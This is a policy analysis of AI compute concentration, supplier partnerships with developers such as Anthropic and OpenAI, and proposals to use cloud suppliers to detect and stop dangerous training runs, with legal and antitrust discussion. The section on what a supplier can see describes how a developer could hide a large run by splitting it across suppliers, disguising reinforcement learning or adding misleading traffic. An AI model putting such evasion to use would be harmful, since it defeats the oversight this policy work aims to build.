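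OpenAI and Anthropic ranked first and third in compute, although they own almost no hardware. Partnerships gave them about as much compute as Google and Meta, two of the richest companies in the world, gave their own laboratories. Google owned around a quarter of the world's AI compute, far more than OpenAI rented, but about half of its AI capacity goes to its cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic.

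The totals include the chips that serve customers, and a popular product needs more of those whether or not its developer can train bigger models. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between serving customers and research, which includes training. A fair test of who can scale would compare research compute alone, which is harder to estimate. The totals also seem to leave out the chips that Microsoft and Amazon use to run the two developers' models for cloud customers, which might add a quarter to each total. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially rough, because outsiders don't know how the parent companies divide their chips.

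A developer can grow large without a cloud partner, as SpaceX's AI unit, formerly xAI, has done. xAI was the only major stand-alone developer that owned most of the compute it used, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. But it had Elon Musk's money and his ability to raise more, which hardly any other start-up could match. Compute alone wasn't enough, either. In 2026 the unit rented out its entire first Colossus data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, to Anthropic, which had more customers than it could serve.

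Much less is known about independent developers, which have neither a wealthy parent company nor a large compute partnership. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers only the largest American developers so far. Because Epoch AI chose them for their size, its estimates can't show how many others tried to scale and failed.

The forecasting company FutureSearch estimates that Reflection AI, an American start-up building open models, has 0.08 to 0.12 gigawatts of compute. That is about 4% to 6% of the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI had a year earlier, and OpenAI has grown a great deal since. Reflection's main contract is with SpaceX, at $150 million a month until 2029, about an eighth of the price PitchBook gives for Anthropic's SpaceX contract. Nvidia is one of Reflection's investors, so even this developer has some backing from a supplier.

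The evidence on Mistral, the French developer, is about its connections. The map by Cen and colleagues, which covers documents up to October 2026, gives Mistral 351 ties to other organisations and xAI 206. Epoch AI's list of the developers with the most compute includes xAI but not Mistral, so the number of ties is a poor guide to size. When Cen and colleagues sorted the network into groups that share many contacts, OpenAI was grouped with Microsoft, AMD and Oracle, and Anthropic with Amazon. Mistral's group was led by three venture capital firms and Samsung, and none of its most connected members was a big cloud company.

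In the same map, compute and hardware are more concentrated than data or models. Ties are spread among 740 companies, but about as unevenly as if 18 companies shared them all equally, and the most connected tenth hold 86% of them. Cen and colleagues conclude that the supply chain as a whole is becoming more concentrated. Their own figures are less clear, because the equivalent number of equal-sized companies has also risen, and that number falls when a network gets more concentrated. They also count relationships regardless of how much money each involves, so a $100 billion contract may count no more than a small one.

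Chinese developers' shortage of compute has different causes, mainly American export controls and the limits of Chinese chip production. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies, and that their share had been falling. This excludes any compute they rent abroad. Because of these other causes, the gap between DeepSeek and OpenAI is almost no evidence about the effect of partnerships. DeepSeek, which uses Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's, is more useful as evidence about scale. Epoch AI considers open models like DeepSeek's to be not far behind the leaders in quality, so a developer with much less compute can stay fairly close.

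### Three developers that stopped

Inflection, Adept and Character.AI set out to train their own large models, and all three gave up on that plan in 2024. Google hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology, much as Microsoft had done with Inflection and Amazon with Adept.

Microsoft and Nvidia had invested in both Inflection and Adept, and Character.AI was a customer of Google's cloud, so none of the three was cut off from suppliers. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 and planned a cluster of 22,000 H100s. That was very large for a start-up, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 at the end of that year, nearly five times as many. In June 2024, Adept announced that it would stop building its own models, citing the effort of raising money for them as one reason. Character.AI said that it would make more use of other developers' models, now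 that so many were available.

A small investment from a supplier was therefore not enough. OpenAI had a promise of $10 billion from Microsoft, Anthropic had up to $4 billion from Amazon, and both had contracts for the compute to spend it on. Inflection might have kept going with a deal like Anthropic's, but few people used its chatbot, Pi, which would have made a supplier less likely to invest $4 billion. Character.AI is the better example of a developer that had demand but couldn't pay for scale, since it had millions of users, most of whom paid nothing.

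### Suppliers pick developers that would have done well anyway

Suppliers choose their partners, so comparisons of developers with and without one are hard to interpret. Amazon backed Anthropic, which had strong researchers and promising models and would probably have grown faster than most developers even without Amazon. Crediting the whole difference between Anthropic and Inflection to Amazon and Google would therefore overstate the effect of the partnerships.

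Revenue figures show how serious the problem is. The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* gives the two developers 89% of AI start-ups' revenue, which is also their share of compute contracts according to AIStockWire. The two percentages measure different groups of companies, so the match is partly coincidence. Still, they are consistent with suppliers signing contracts with whichever developers have the customers.

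They also fit the opposite idea, that customers go to whoever has the compute. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a loop in which compute makes models better, better models attract customers, and their spending pays for more compute. A developer's early partnership could then matter a lot, even if its later contracts only reflect its success. Data from a single point in 2026 can't show whether a developer's contracts led to its success or resulted from it.

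One better comparison follows a single developer through a change in its terms, since its talent and reputation stay roughly the same. OpenAI had to buy all its compute from Microsoft until January 2025, and could then buy some of it elsewhere. Its capacity grew about threefold in each year, from 0.2 to 0.6 gigawatts in 2024 and from 0.6 to 1.9 in 2025, so exclusivity doesn't seem to have held it back much in 2024. But Microsoft had started to build less for OpenAI by then, so OpenAI might have grown more slowly in 2025 if it had still been limited to Microsoft. Some of the capacity that opened in 2025 must also date from decisions made under the old terms, because data centres take so long to build.

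Another method is to compare developers that looked alike just before a supplier chose between them. In the middle of 2023, Anthropic and Inflection had each raised roughly $1.5 billion. Amazon and Google then invested far more in Anthropic, which had more than a million H100-equivalents two and a half years later, while Inflection had stopped training large models. This comparison controls for early funding but not for any difference in model quality. It also covers only one pair, and it would take ten or twenty to say much.

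Delays unrelated to the developer would give the clearest evidence. If a storm or a late grid connection delays one developer's data centre by six months, its rivals' progress over those months gives a reasonable idea of how much progress it lost. A supplier may put a favoured customer first when chips are late, so an investigator would need to use delays that the supplier couldn't shift to another customer. Companies rarely publish delivery dates, but a competition authority could ask for them.

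An authority could also compare the terms a supplier offers different developers. SpaceX rents GPUs to Anthropic, Google and Reflection under contracts it signed in 2026. If Reflection pays more for the same chip, or gets it later, its size or lack of a partnership puts it at a direct disadvantage. The published terms don't show whether this is happening, because SpaceX and Reflection haven't said how many chips Reflection gets for its $150 million a month. FutureSearch had to guess the price to estimate Reflection's capacity.

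The evidence so far suggests that a developer almost needs a large partnership or a very rich owner to reach the scale of the top five, since all five had one or the other. It is much less certain whether suppliers' choices changed which start-ups got there. If they did, I think the choices made from 2019 to 2023 mattered more than any deal signed since, because OpenAI and Anthropic then had little revenue and few other ways to pay for compute.

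### Ways round the large contracts

A developer that can't get capacity from the large cloud providers can try a neocloud. According to Epoch AI, the five largest owners of AI chips (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chip makers have good reason to support other buyers because Google and Amazon design their own chips. Nvidia has invested in CoreWeave, Lambda and Nscale, and AMD's venture arm has invested in TensorWave, which runs only AMD hardware.

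Much of this new capacity goes to the same two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity* (Dina, 2026) reports a six-year deal for sites that will serve only OpenAI, with the first capacity due in the first half of 2027. The 457MW is nearly a quarter of the roughly 2 gigawatts TensorWave has secured, and about four times Reflection's total capacity. Lambda and Nscale have signed contracts with Anthropic worth tens of billions of dollars.

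The way neoclouds raise money pushes them towards large customers. A neocloud has to borrow most of the cost of its chips and buildings against the rent its customers have promised. Nscale's revenue is tiny compared with its contract with Anthropic, so it must find most of the money elsewhere before it can deliver. Fewer lenders would lend against a start-up's contract than against Anthropic's, even if the start-up offered a higher price. Developers also take a risk if they plan a training run around a contract that depends on money the neocloud hasn't yet raised.

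Buying compute at short notice works for a developer with plenty of revenue. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, about half of its compute bill that quarter, so a lot of capacity was available outside long contracts. But Rijo quotes Anthropic as naming this compute first among the reasons for its operating loss. Reflection pays SpaceX about $450 million a quarter, less than a tenth of what Anthropic spent on short-term compute alone. Smaller developers have to bid against that spending, and Microsoft's chief executive has said the company was turning away small laboratories that wanted to rent chips.

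Developers can also lease data centres themselves, as Anthropic does through its Anthropic Direct programme. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. That is about $25 billion a year, more than the yearly minimum Anthropic owes to Google or to Amazon. Anthropic expects the programme to take a growing share of its compute spending and to save money in the long run.

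Anthropic Direct reduces the company's dependence on cloud companies as landlords, but does less to reduce its heavy dependence on Broadcom and Google for chips and credit. The approach is also open only to developers that lenders trust with very long commitments. Anthropic started signing these leases when its revenue was running at tens of billions of dollars a year, so the approach seems to suit developers that have already scaled more than newcomers.

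The two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have added suppliers easily, which is the strongest evidence that partnerships don't decide everything. In April 2026, Anthropic expanded its deals with Amazon and Google and signed with CoreWeave, and a month later it rented a data centre from a direct competitor. OpenAI added both Google and Amazon in 2025. Both developers also raised very large sums from investors who sell no compute. By 2026, no single supplier could have stopped either of them from growing, though this is much less true of a developer with a hundredth of their revenue.

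Smaller developers might get their best chance if the boom ends badly. PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust* covers a study from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. In the study's model, companies compete for a few dominant positions by committing too much, too early, and a larger boom leads to a deeper bust. If OpenAI or Anthropic had to give up capacity, anyone who still had cash could rent it, probably at a much lower price. But investors would be frightened, and the developers that most needed cheap compute could be unable to borrow the money to rent it.

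## Using compute suppliers to enforce safety rules

Competition authorities worry that AI developers depend on too few compute suppliers, but some AI safety researchers think this dependence could help enforce safety rules. Governments find data and algorithms hard to control because a developer can copy them in seconds and store them anywhere. A cluster of 100,000 chips is easier to control because it needs a building, a power line and usually a supplier. If a developer began training a model that was too dangerous, the supplier could notice, tell the government and cut the developer off.

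### Where the idea came from

Banks must check who their customers are, keep records and report suspicious activity. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require compute providers to do much the same with customers who train the most advanced models. The government would set a threshold, measured in compute, and adjust it as the technology changed. It would also tell providers what to record and whom to report, build up enough expertise to run the scheme, and persuade other countries to join. Egan and Heim did not expect the scheme to address every risk from AI.

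A few months later, Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024) made the broader argument for governing AI through compute in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Compute is detectable, because a large cluster uses a lot of space and electricity. It is excludable, because a supplier can refuse to deliver a chip or switch off a rented one, while nobody can take back a published algorithm. It is also countable, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips. They also warned that badly designed controls could threaten privacy and concentrate power.

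In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues (2024) describe how a cloud company would protect its customers' systems from theft, keep records, check facts for the government and enforce rules by refusing service. To check facts, the company would confirm who the customer is, identify the type of job running and measure the compute it uses.

Counting a training run's operations is the easiest part of enforcement, because the supplier bills for the chips and so knows how many the customer used and for how long. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for a training run. An Nvidia H100 can do about 10^15 16-bit operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14. A run on 30,000 H100s would then do 1.2 × 10^19 operations a second and reach the threshold after about 96 days.

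A fixed compute threshold goes out of date quickly, so Egan and Heim were right to want one that changes over time. Anthropic had the equivalent of about 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025. A single run using all of them would have passed 10^26 operations in about two and a half days.

### The customer-identification rule

The US government came closest to adopting the idea on 29 January 2024, when the Department of Commerce proposed a rule for companies that rent out computing infrastructure. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) explains that American providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers used their services to train large AI models. The Secretary of Commerce could have banned or restricted customers from particular countries.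 ("IaaS" is infrastructure as a service, the trade's name for rented computing.)

The rule did not settle which models it covered. It applied to large models that could help with cyberattacks, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* points out that this could include every sufficiently large model, and that the Secretary would set the size threshold later. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the definition of covered services was incoherent, that the standards for checking customers were too vague, and that the rule ignored how little some providers can find out about their customers.

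Even if Commerce had finished the rule, it would not have applied to the developers with the most compute. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are American, and the rule dealt only with foreign customers. It was mainly meant to find out whether foreign hackers or governments were using American data centres. Under Biden's order, American developers were to report large training runs to the government themselves.

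Commerce based its proposed rule on a 2021 executive order on cyberattacks and Biden's executive order on AI, according to Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*. President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025. Two months later the rule was still only a proposal, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The 2021 order could still support the rule's identity checks, but the part about AI training had lost most of its legal basis.

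### What a supplier can see

| Question | What the supplier can tell |
|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | Easy to answer for a contract worth billions, harder if a reseller or shell company stands in between |
| How many chips did it use, and for how long? | Exactly, on the supplier's own machines |
| Is it training a model or serving users? | Usually, from the pattern of traffic |
| How much compute did the whole run take? | Only the part on the supplier's own machines |
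| What data went in, and what can the model do? | Nothing, without opening the customer's files or testing the model |
| Did the developer follow its own safety plan? | Nothing |

A supplier can often recognise training without reading any of the customer's data. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange results in step, and little traffic leaves the building. A service with millions of users instead receives many small requests from outside, and their number rises and falls over the day. Some newer training methods are harder to recognise. In reinforcement learning, a model produces huge numbers of practice answers and learns from the good ones, so much of the work looks like serving users. A developer could also add misleading traffic to hide a run.

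Using several suppliers is a simpler way to avoid detection, though a developer may also do it for ordinary business reasons. If three suppliers each provide a third of a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations, each sees fewer than 10^26. An even split is awkward because chips working on one run mostly have to be close together, but a developer can easily do the main training with Amazon and the later stages with Google. Only the developer, or a government that collects reports from every supplier, can add up the total.

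Suppliers will also see less of how their compute is used as the largest developers take over more of the work of running the machines. A cloud company that runs the machines has detailed records of its customer's use, but under Anthropic Direct there is no cloud company. A landlord that provides only the building and power can read an electricity meter, which shows roughly how heavily the chips are used, but not for what. A finance company that owns the racks sees even less.

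These limits matter less if the supplier's job is to check what a developer says about its compute. If a developer promised not to do any training runs above a certain size for six months, its suppliers' records could reveal a breach, much as a bank's records let a financial auditor confirm a client's balance. The records couldn't prove that a model was safe, because many of the claims that matter most for safety, such as whether a model tries to deceive its testers, have little to do with the amount of compute.

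### Partners as enforcers

Partnerships help with the part of enforcement that depends on information. They often include data and consultation rights, which let a supplier learn more about the developer than it would under an ordinary rental contract. A partner with rights to advance notice, for example, might hear about a risky project months before the chips are switched on.

Owning shares in an AI developer makes it much harder for a supplier to refuse it compute. If cutting Anthropic off lowered the value of Amazon's $238.7 billion holding by only 5%, Amazon would lose about $12 billion, slightly more than Anthropic must spend with it in an average year. It would probably lose much of that spending too. American rules bar accounting firms from owning shares in the companies they audit, because an auditor with shares has a reason to overlook problems. Amazon would have a similar conflict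 of interest if it enforced safety rules on Anthropic, whose shares are among its most valuable assets.

A supplier that competes with the developer has the opposite bias, toward strictness, because a safety concern would give it a respectable reason to withhold compute from a rival, which might already be profitable. Google has both biases because it owns part of Anthropic and also owns Gemini. The biases wouldn't necessarily cancel out, since Google could be lenient with Anthropic, where it has a lot to lose, and strict with a small developer in which it owns nothing.

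Contracts also limit suppliers' ability to refuse service. Suppliers with long contracts, such as Google and Amazon, can normally leave early only if the customer seriously breaches the contract. Training a dangerous model would count as a breach only if the contract had a term about it or a law forbade it. From early 2027, SpaceX can leave without a breach, but it must give 90 days' notice. That is about as long as the 96-day run in the example above, so it would come too late to stop a run already under way.

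Of Anthropic's compute suppliers, SpaceX could most easily do serious damage by withdrawing, because its contract may be Anthropic's largest by yearly spending. SpaceX also has no publicly known stake in Anthropic that would discourage it from leaving. But because it trains competing models, its refusal to supply compute on safety grounds would be one of the hardest to trust. If any other supplier refused alone, Anthropic could replace at least part of the lost capacity elsewhere.

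A scheme that relied on cloud companies would also miss developers that supply their own compute. Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI unit used 3.2 million of the 6.1 million H100-equivalents used by the five largest developers. The supplier and the developer were therefore essentially the same company for a little over half of that compute. Rules on rented compute alone would burden OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google and Meta, giving companies that own their hardware a competitive advantage.

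A government could instead apply the rules further up the supply chain, to the companies that make the chips. Nvidia sells to Meta and SpaceX, and almost every developer depends on TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Google's. This stage is a chokepoint because it has so few suppliers that their refusal to supply a developer could stop it from training its next model. But refusing to sell new chips doesn't affect the chips a developer already has. Similarly, American export controls have limited what Nvidia may sell in China since 2022, but they can't switch off chips already there.

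### The Pentagon and Anthropic's suppliers

In 2026 the US government tried to use companies' military contracts to isolate Anthropic, and the order was broad enough to cover compute. The dispute was about two limits Anthropic had placed on military use of Claude, not about dangerous training.

The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Otherwise he would label the company a supply-chain risk. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production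 Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

After Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this barred military suppliers from renting chips to Anthropic. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia supplied the military and had also invested billions in Anthropic, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the ban could be disastrous for Anthropic.

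The suppliers kept working with Anthropic. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that it could continue on projects unrelated to defence, and Google and Amazon took the same position (*Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work*, 2026). Reuters' *Microsoft backs Anthropic in amicus brief* (2026) reports that Microsoft went further on 10 March by asking the court to pause the designation. Microsoft had its own reasons for asking, and MLex's *Microsoft backs Anthropic bid for restraining order against supply chain risk designation* (2026) quotes its complaint that it would have to "act immediately to alter existing product and contract configurations" with the department.

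Other companies gave in faster. Lockheed Martin said it would follow the president's direction and look for other models, and expected little disruption because it did not depend on any single model, according to Fortune (2026). More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the designation. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

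These responses suggest that companies comply most readily when they lose little by complying. But the case is a poor test of whether suppliers would carry out a valid order, because their lawyers had good reason to think Hegseth lacked the power to ban all business with Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute allowed such a ban.

The legal position is complicated because Hegseth relied on two different statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts.

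| Government action | What it restricted | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's announcement of 27 February | All business between military contractors and Anthropic | A federal judge in California ruled it unlawful in August |
| Designation under section 3252 of the defence procurement code | Anthropic's products in national security systems | The same judge ruled it unlawful |
| Designation under a 2018 law on supply-chain security | Claude in the department's systems, including through contractors | An appeals court in Washington upheld it by 2–1 in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

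The California judge decided that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair hearing before acting. She called the ban on commercial activity a secondary boycott, which puts pressure on a target through the companies that deal with it. The government had argued that Hegseth can't have meant what he wrote, since he had no authority to order such a ban. She replied that the department could still enforce it quietly by not renewing contracts. When she had asked in March whether the government would agree to an order blocking the ban, its lawyer refused and said the department would "take action as needed".

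The Washington court interpreted a broader statute. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny its use. The definition, it wrote, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deliberate subversion and deception, not at a contractor that is open about its restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

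Under the majority's reading, a cloud company that reserved the right to shut down an unsafe model could also be denying the military a function it had paid for. The company's good intentions wouldn't protect it, at least where the model ran in the department's systems. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, makes a related complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk.

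The ruling may not last. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-government panels in three major cases since 2018. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems, but its contractors are free to sell compute to Anthropic.

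### Why suppliers can't simply agree to refuse

Because a developer can replace one supplier with another, refusal works only if most suppliers refuse together. That creates a problem under US competition law. A company may generally choose its customers as long as it decides alone, but an agreement among competitors not to serve someone is a group boycott. Courts are most suspicious of a boycott when its members control something the target can't do without. A joint refusal by Google, Amazon and Microsoft to sell compute would fit that description well, and it would look more like an illegal boycott the more effective it was as a safety measure.

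A safety motive is a weak defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineering society that had banned its members from competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the court held that competitors can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is unsafe. Companies may still cooperate on safety in narrower ways, such as setting technical standards or sharing information about vulnerabilities, if they don't use it to restrict output or shut out a rival.

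AI developers ran into this problem themselves in September 2026. On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for companies to slow the development of advanced AI together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX's AI unit and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued six days later on behalf of a proposed nationwide class, arguing that a coordinated slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. They did not object to any company slowing down on its own.

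The subscribers still have to show that the companies made an agreement and did not just express the same opinion in public. They point to the timing and to a July statement, signed by senior employees of several laboratories, that referred to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The companies could answer that the statement asked the government to act, and that asking for regulation is legal.

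Amodei had anticipated this difficulty and wrote that it would help if the government mediated the talks between companies "or at least" enabled them. AI companies then asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability so that they could coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce put the question of an exemption to a group of contributors. One option was that no exemption is needed because existing law is already enough to distinguish narrow, genuine safety cooperation from a cartel.

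Whether the request was self-serving depends on who would have to slow down. If only the four leaders did, smaller developers could catch up, which would work against the leaders' interests. If the leaders also persuaded suppliers to refuse large training runs to everyone else, newcomers would be stuck at their current size while the leaders kept their lead. Google and SpaceX are both leading developers and compute suppliers. They could check and enforce a limit on Anthropic, because it runs much of its work on their machines, but no outside supplier could do the same to Google. An exemption for talks about the pace of research would threaten competition much less than one that let companies coordinate who gets compute.

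A law that ordered each supplier to refuse would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because the suppliers wouldn't need to agree on anything. The administration has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, a group of companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

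Three of these companies sell compute or chips to the others, so the accord covers suppliers as well as developers. But the reported deadlines concern each company's own controls, and don't make Google or Nvidia responsible for what their customers do. Amazon and Microsoft, two of Anthropic's largest suppliers, are not among the six. An outside auditor should still judge a developer better than its supplier would, provided the auditor owns no shares in the developer and sells no competing model. The auditor could also compare suppliers' records with the developer's account of its training runs.

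### The case against giving suppliers this power

A cloud company that cut off a developer would be making a decision with huge public consequences while answering mainly to its shareholders. The developer's only protection would be its contract. When the government excluded Anthropic, it had to give reasons and defend them in two courts, one of which decided they were a pretext. A supplier can refuse a new order without giving a reason, and a developer that suspected a commercial motive would have to prove it.

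Governments could also use suppliers for aims other than safety. Hegseth's ban targeted Anthropic because it insisted on restrictions that it considered necessary for safety. The ban partly failed because the law gave him no power over contractors' other business. A statute that let officials order cloud companies to stop serving a developer would give that power to every later administration, including ones that wanted fewer safeguards. Supporters of compute controls can reply that courts would review such orders, and a judge did block the ban on Anthropic within a month. But the Washington court refused in April to suspend the other designation, which was still in force months later.

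A supplier that inspected a training run closely enough to judge it would learn a great deal about how its customer builds models, adding to the sensitive information that already worried FTC staff. Developers would have good reason to encrypt their work, buy their own hardware or move to countries with looser rules. If they did, the supplier would see less than it does now. Compliance would also be hardest for neoclouds, which have fewer lawyers and engineers than the big cloud companies and which some smaller developers depend on for capacity.

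The best argument for using suppliers despite these objections is that few other methods would work quickly. A regulator can fine a developer, but it would probably need the supplier's help to stop a training run the same day. This is a good reason to have an emergency procedure, but a much weaker reason to let suppliers decide when to use it. Most of the objections concern suppliers judging developers and refusing to serve them. They are less serious if suppliers only record who used how many chips and for how long, report this under a legal duty, and cut a customer off when a public body orders it and a court can promptly review the order. Even then, someone would have to check the suppliers' own training runs, because no outside supplier would be there to report them.

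## Matching a remedy to the harm

A remedy for one harm can leave another untouched or make it worse. Suppose Google delivered Anthropic's chips late because it wanted them for Gemini. Forcing Google to sell its Anthropic shares wouldn't bring the chips any sooner. It would also remove one of Google's reasons to deliver them, because, as a shareholder, Google loses money when Anthropic does badly.

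An authority can avoid this kind of mistake by working in order:

1. Name the harm and the developer that suffers it, and find evidence such as late deliveries, higher prices or an internal document. A supplier's stake is not a harm by itself.
2. Choose the lightest remedy that would stop the harm, meaning the one that changes least and is easiest to reverse.
3. Add up the finance the developer could lose, and ask whether it could replace the money in time.
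4. Check whether the remedy would stop a supplier from carrying out a lawful safety order.

| Harm | Lightest remedy likely to work | Heavier step if that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Refused supply | End the exclusive terms behind the refusal | A duty to supply, or sale of the stake in the favoured developer |
| Worse terms | A duty to treat customers equally | An outside monitor with access to prices and delivery dates |
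| Leaked information | A barrier between the supplier's sales staff and its model builders | Loss of consultation and data rights |
| Lock-in | Free data transfer and compatible software | Limits on the length of minimum commitments |
| Booked-up capacity | Disclosure of large reservations | Release of unused capacity, or public compute |

### Selling the stakes

In the Google search case, the US Justice Department tried to make a supplier sell its stakes in AI companies. In August 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in online search. That November the department proposed that Google sell its stakes in AI companies whose products compete with search, including Anthropic, and make no more such investments. Chatbots might one day replace search engines, and the department worried that Google could reduce that threat by owning parts of the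 companies that develop chatbots.

Anthropic told the court in February 2025 that losing Google's investment would give an advantage to OpenAI and Microsoft. A month later the department dropped its proposal for a forced sale. It said that barring Google from AI investments could have "unintended consequences" and asked instead for advance notice of new investments.

Mehta's September 2025 ruling let Google keep its stakes in AI developers. He barred Google from exclusive deals to distribute its search engine, Chrome browser and Gemini app, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. In December he set a one-year limit on deals that make a Google product the default.

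The department was probably right to drop the sale. Google has since invested roughly $30 billion more in Anthropic. Given how much Anthropic raised from other investors, it could have raised that money elsewhere by 2026, but in early 2025 it was much smaller. Anthropic had an interest in keeping Google's money, but its argument was sound, because OpenAI would have kept Microsoft's backing.

Forced sales have worked in other industries. The chemical company du Pont sold paint and fabrics to General Motors and owned about 23% of GM's shares. In 1957, nearly 40 years after du Pont bought the shares, the Supreme Court ruled the stake illegal because it was likely to shut other suppliers out of GM's business. A lower court let du Pont keep the shares without voting rights, but in 1961 the Supreme Court required du Pont to sell them all. Amazon and Google therefore can't assume that non-voting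 shares would protect them in an American court.

A quick sale of Google's shares in Anthropic could now also hurt Anthropic. At the offering price, the shares are worth nearly $150 billion, almost twice what Anthropic raised in its record share sale. Selling them all at once would push the price down and make it harder for Anthropic to raise money by issuing new shares. A safer model would be Du Pont's disposal, in which the company gave most of the shares to its own stockholders and spread the process over several years.

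### Capping what a supplier may own

An ownership cap lets a supplier keep investing in a developer but limits the size of its stake. The UK imposed one after the satellite broadcaster BSkyB bought 17.9% of its competitor ITV in 2006. The authorities found that this gave BSkyB material influence over ITV, and the government ordered it to cut the stake below 7.5%. BSkyB fought the order until 2010, then sold shares for little more than a third of what it had paid.

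Amazon's stake in Anthropic is capped at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, but each company can waive its own cap. An authority could make the caps binding, but the benefit would be small, because a supplier's own models usually give it a much stronger reason to withhold compute than a minority stake does.

A cap on shares can also lead investors to lend instead, as Anthropic's caps already do. A lender can demand conditions that a shareholder can't, and a young developer may find it harder to repay a loan than to give up a few more percent of its shares. An authority that wants to limit influence should look at the loan terms as well.

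### Ending exclusivity without ending the finance

Banning exclusive supply removes the restriction and leaves the investment in place. OpenAI's history suggests that an established developer would lose little funding under such a ban. As Microsoft loosened its exclusive terms, OpenAI raised more money and signed larger contracts, including with Microsoft.

A blanket ban on exclusive deals could still have hurt OpenAI in 2019, when Microsoft was apparently its only willing backer and got exclusivity in return. A time limit seems better, because a small developer could offer two or three years of exclusivity to attract its first backer and then be free to buy compute elsewhere. Judge Mehta's one-year limit on Google's default deals is a stricter version of this rule.

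The ban would also have to cover terms with a similar effect, such as the conditions on Broadcom's credit to Anthropic and on Amazon's remaining investment in OpenAI. Neither developer has promised to avoid other suppliers, but each would lose financing by switching to one. An authority could let suppliers attach conditions, such as a minimum spend, to money they have already paid for compute, while forbidding conditions that depend on what the developer buys from others.

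### Making it easier to change clouds

British regulators have spent years examining how hard it is to leave a cloud company. According to the timeline in the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation*, the communications regulator Ofcom opened a study in October 2022 and referred the market to the CMA a year later. In its final decision in July 2025, the CMA concluded that competition was "not working well", according to DCD's *"Competition is not working well," says UK CMA*.

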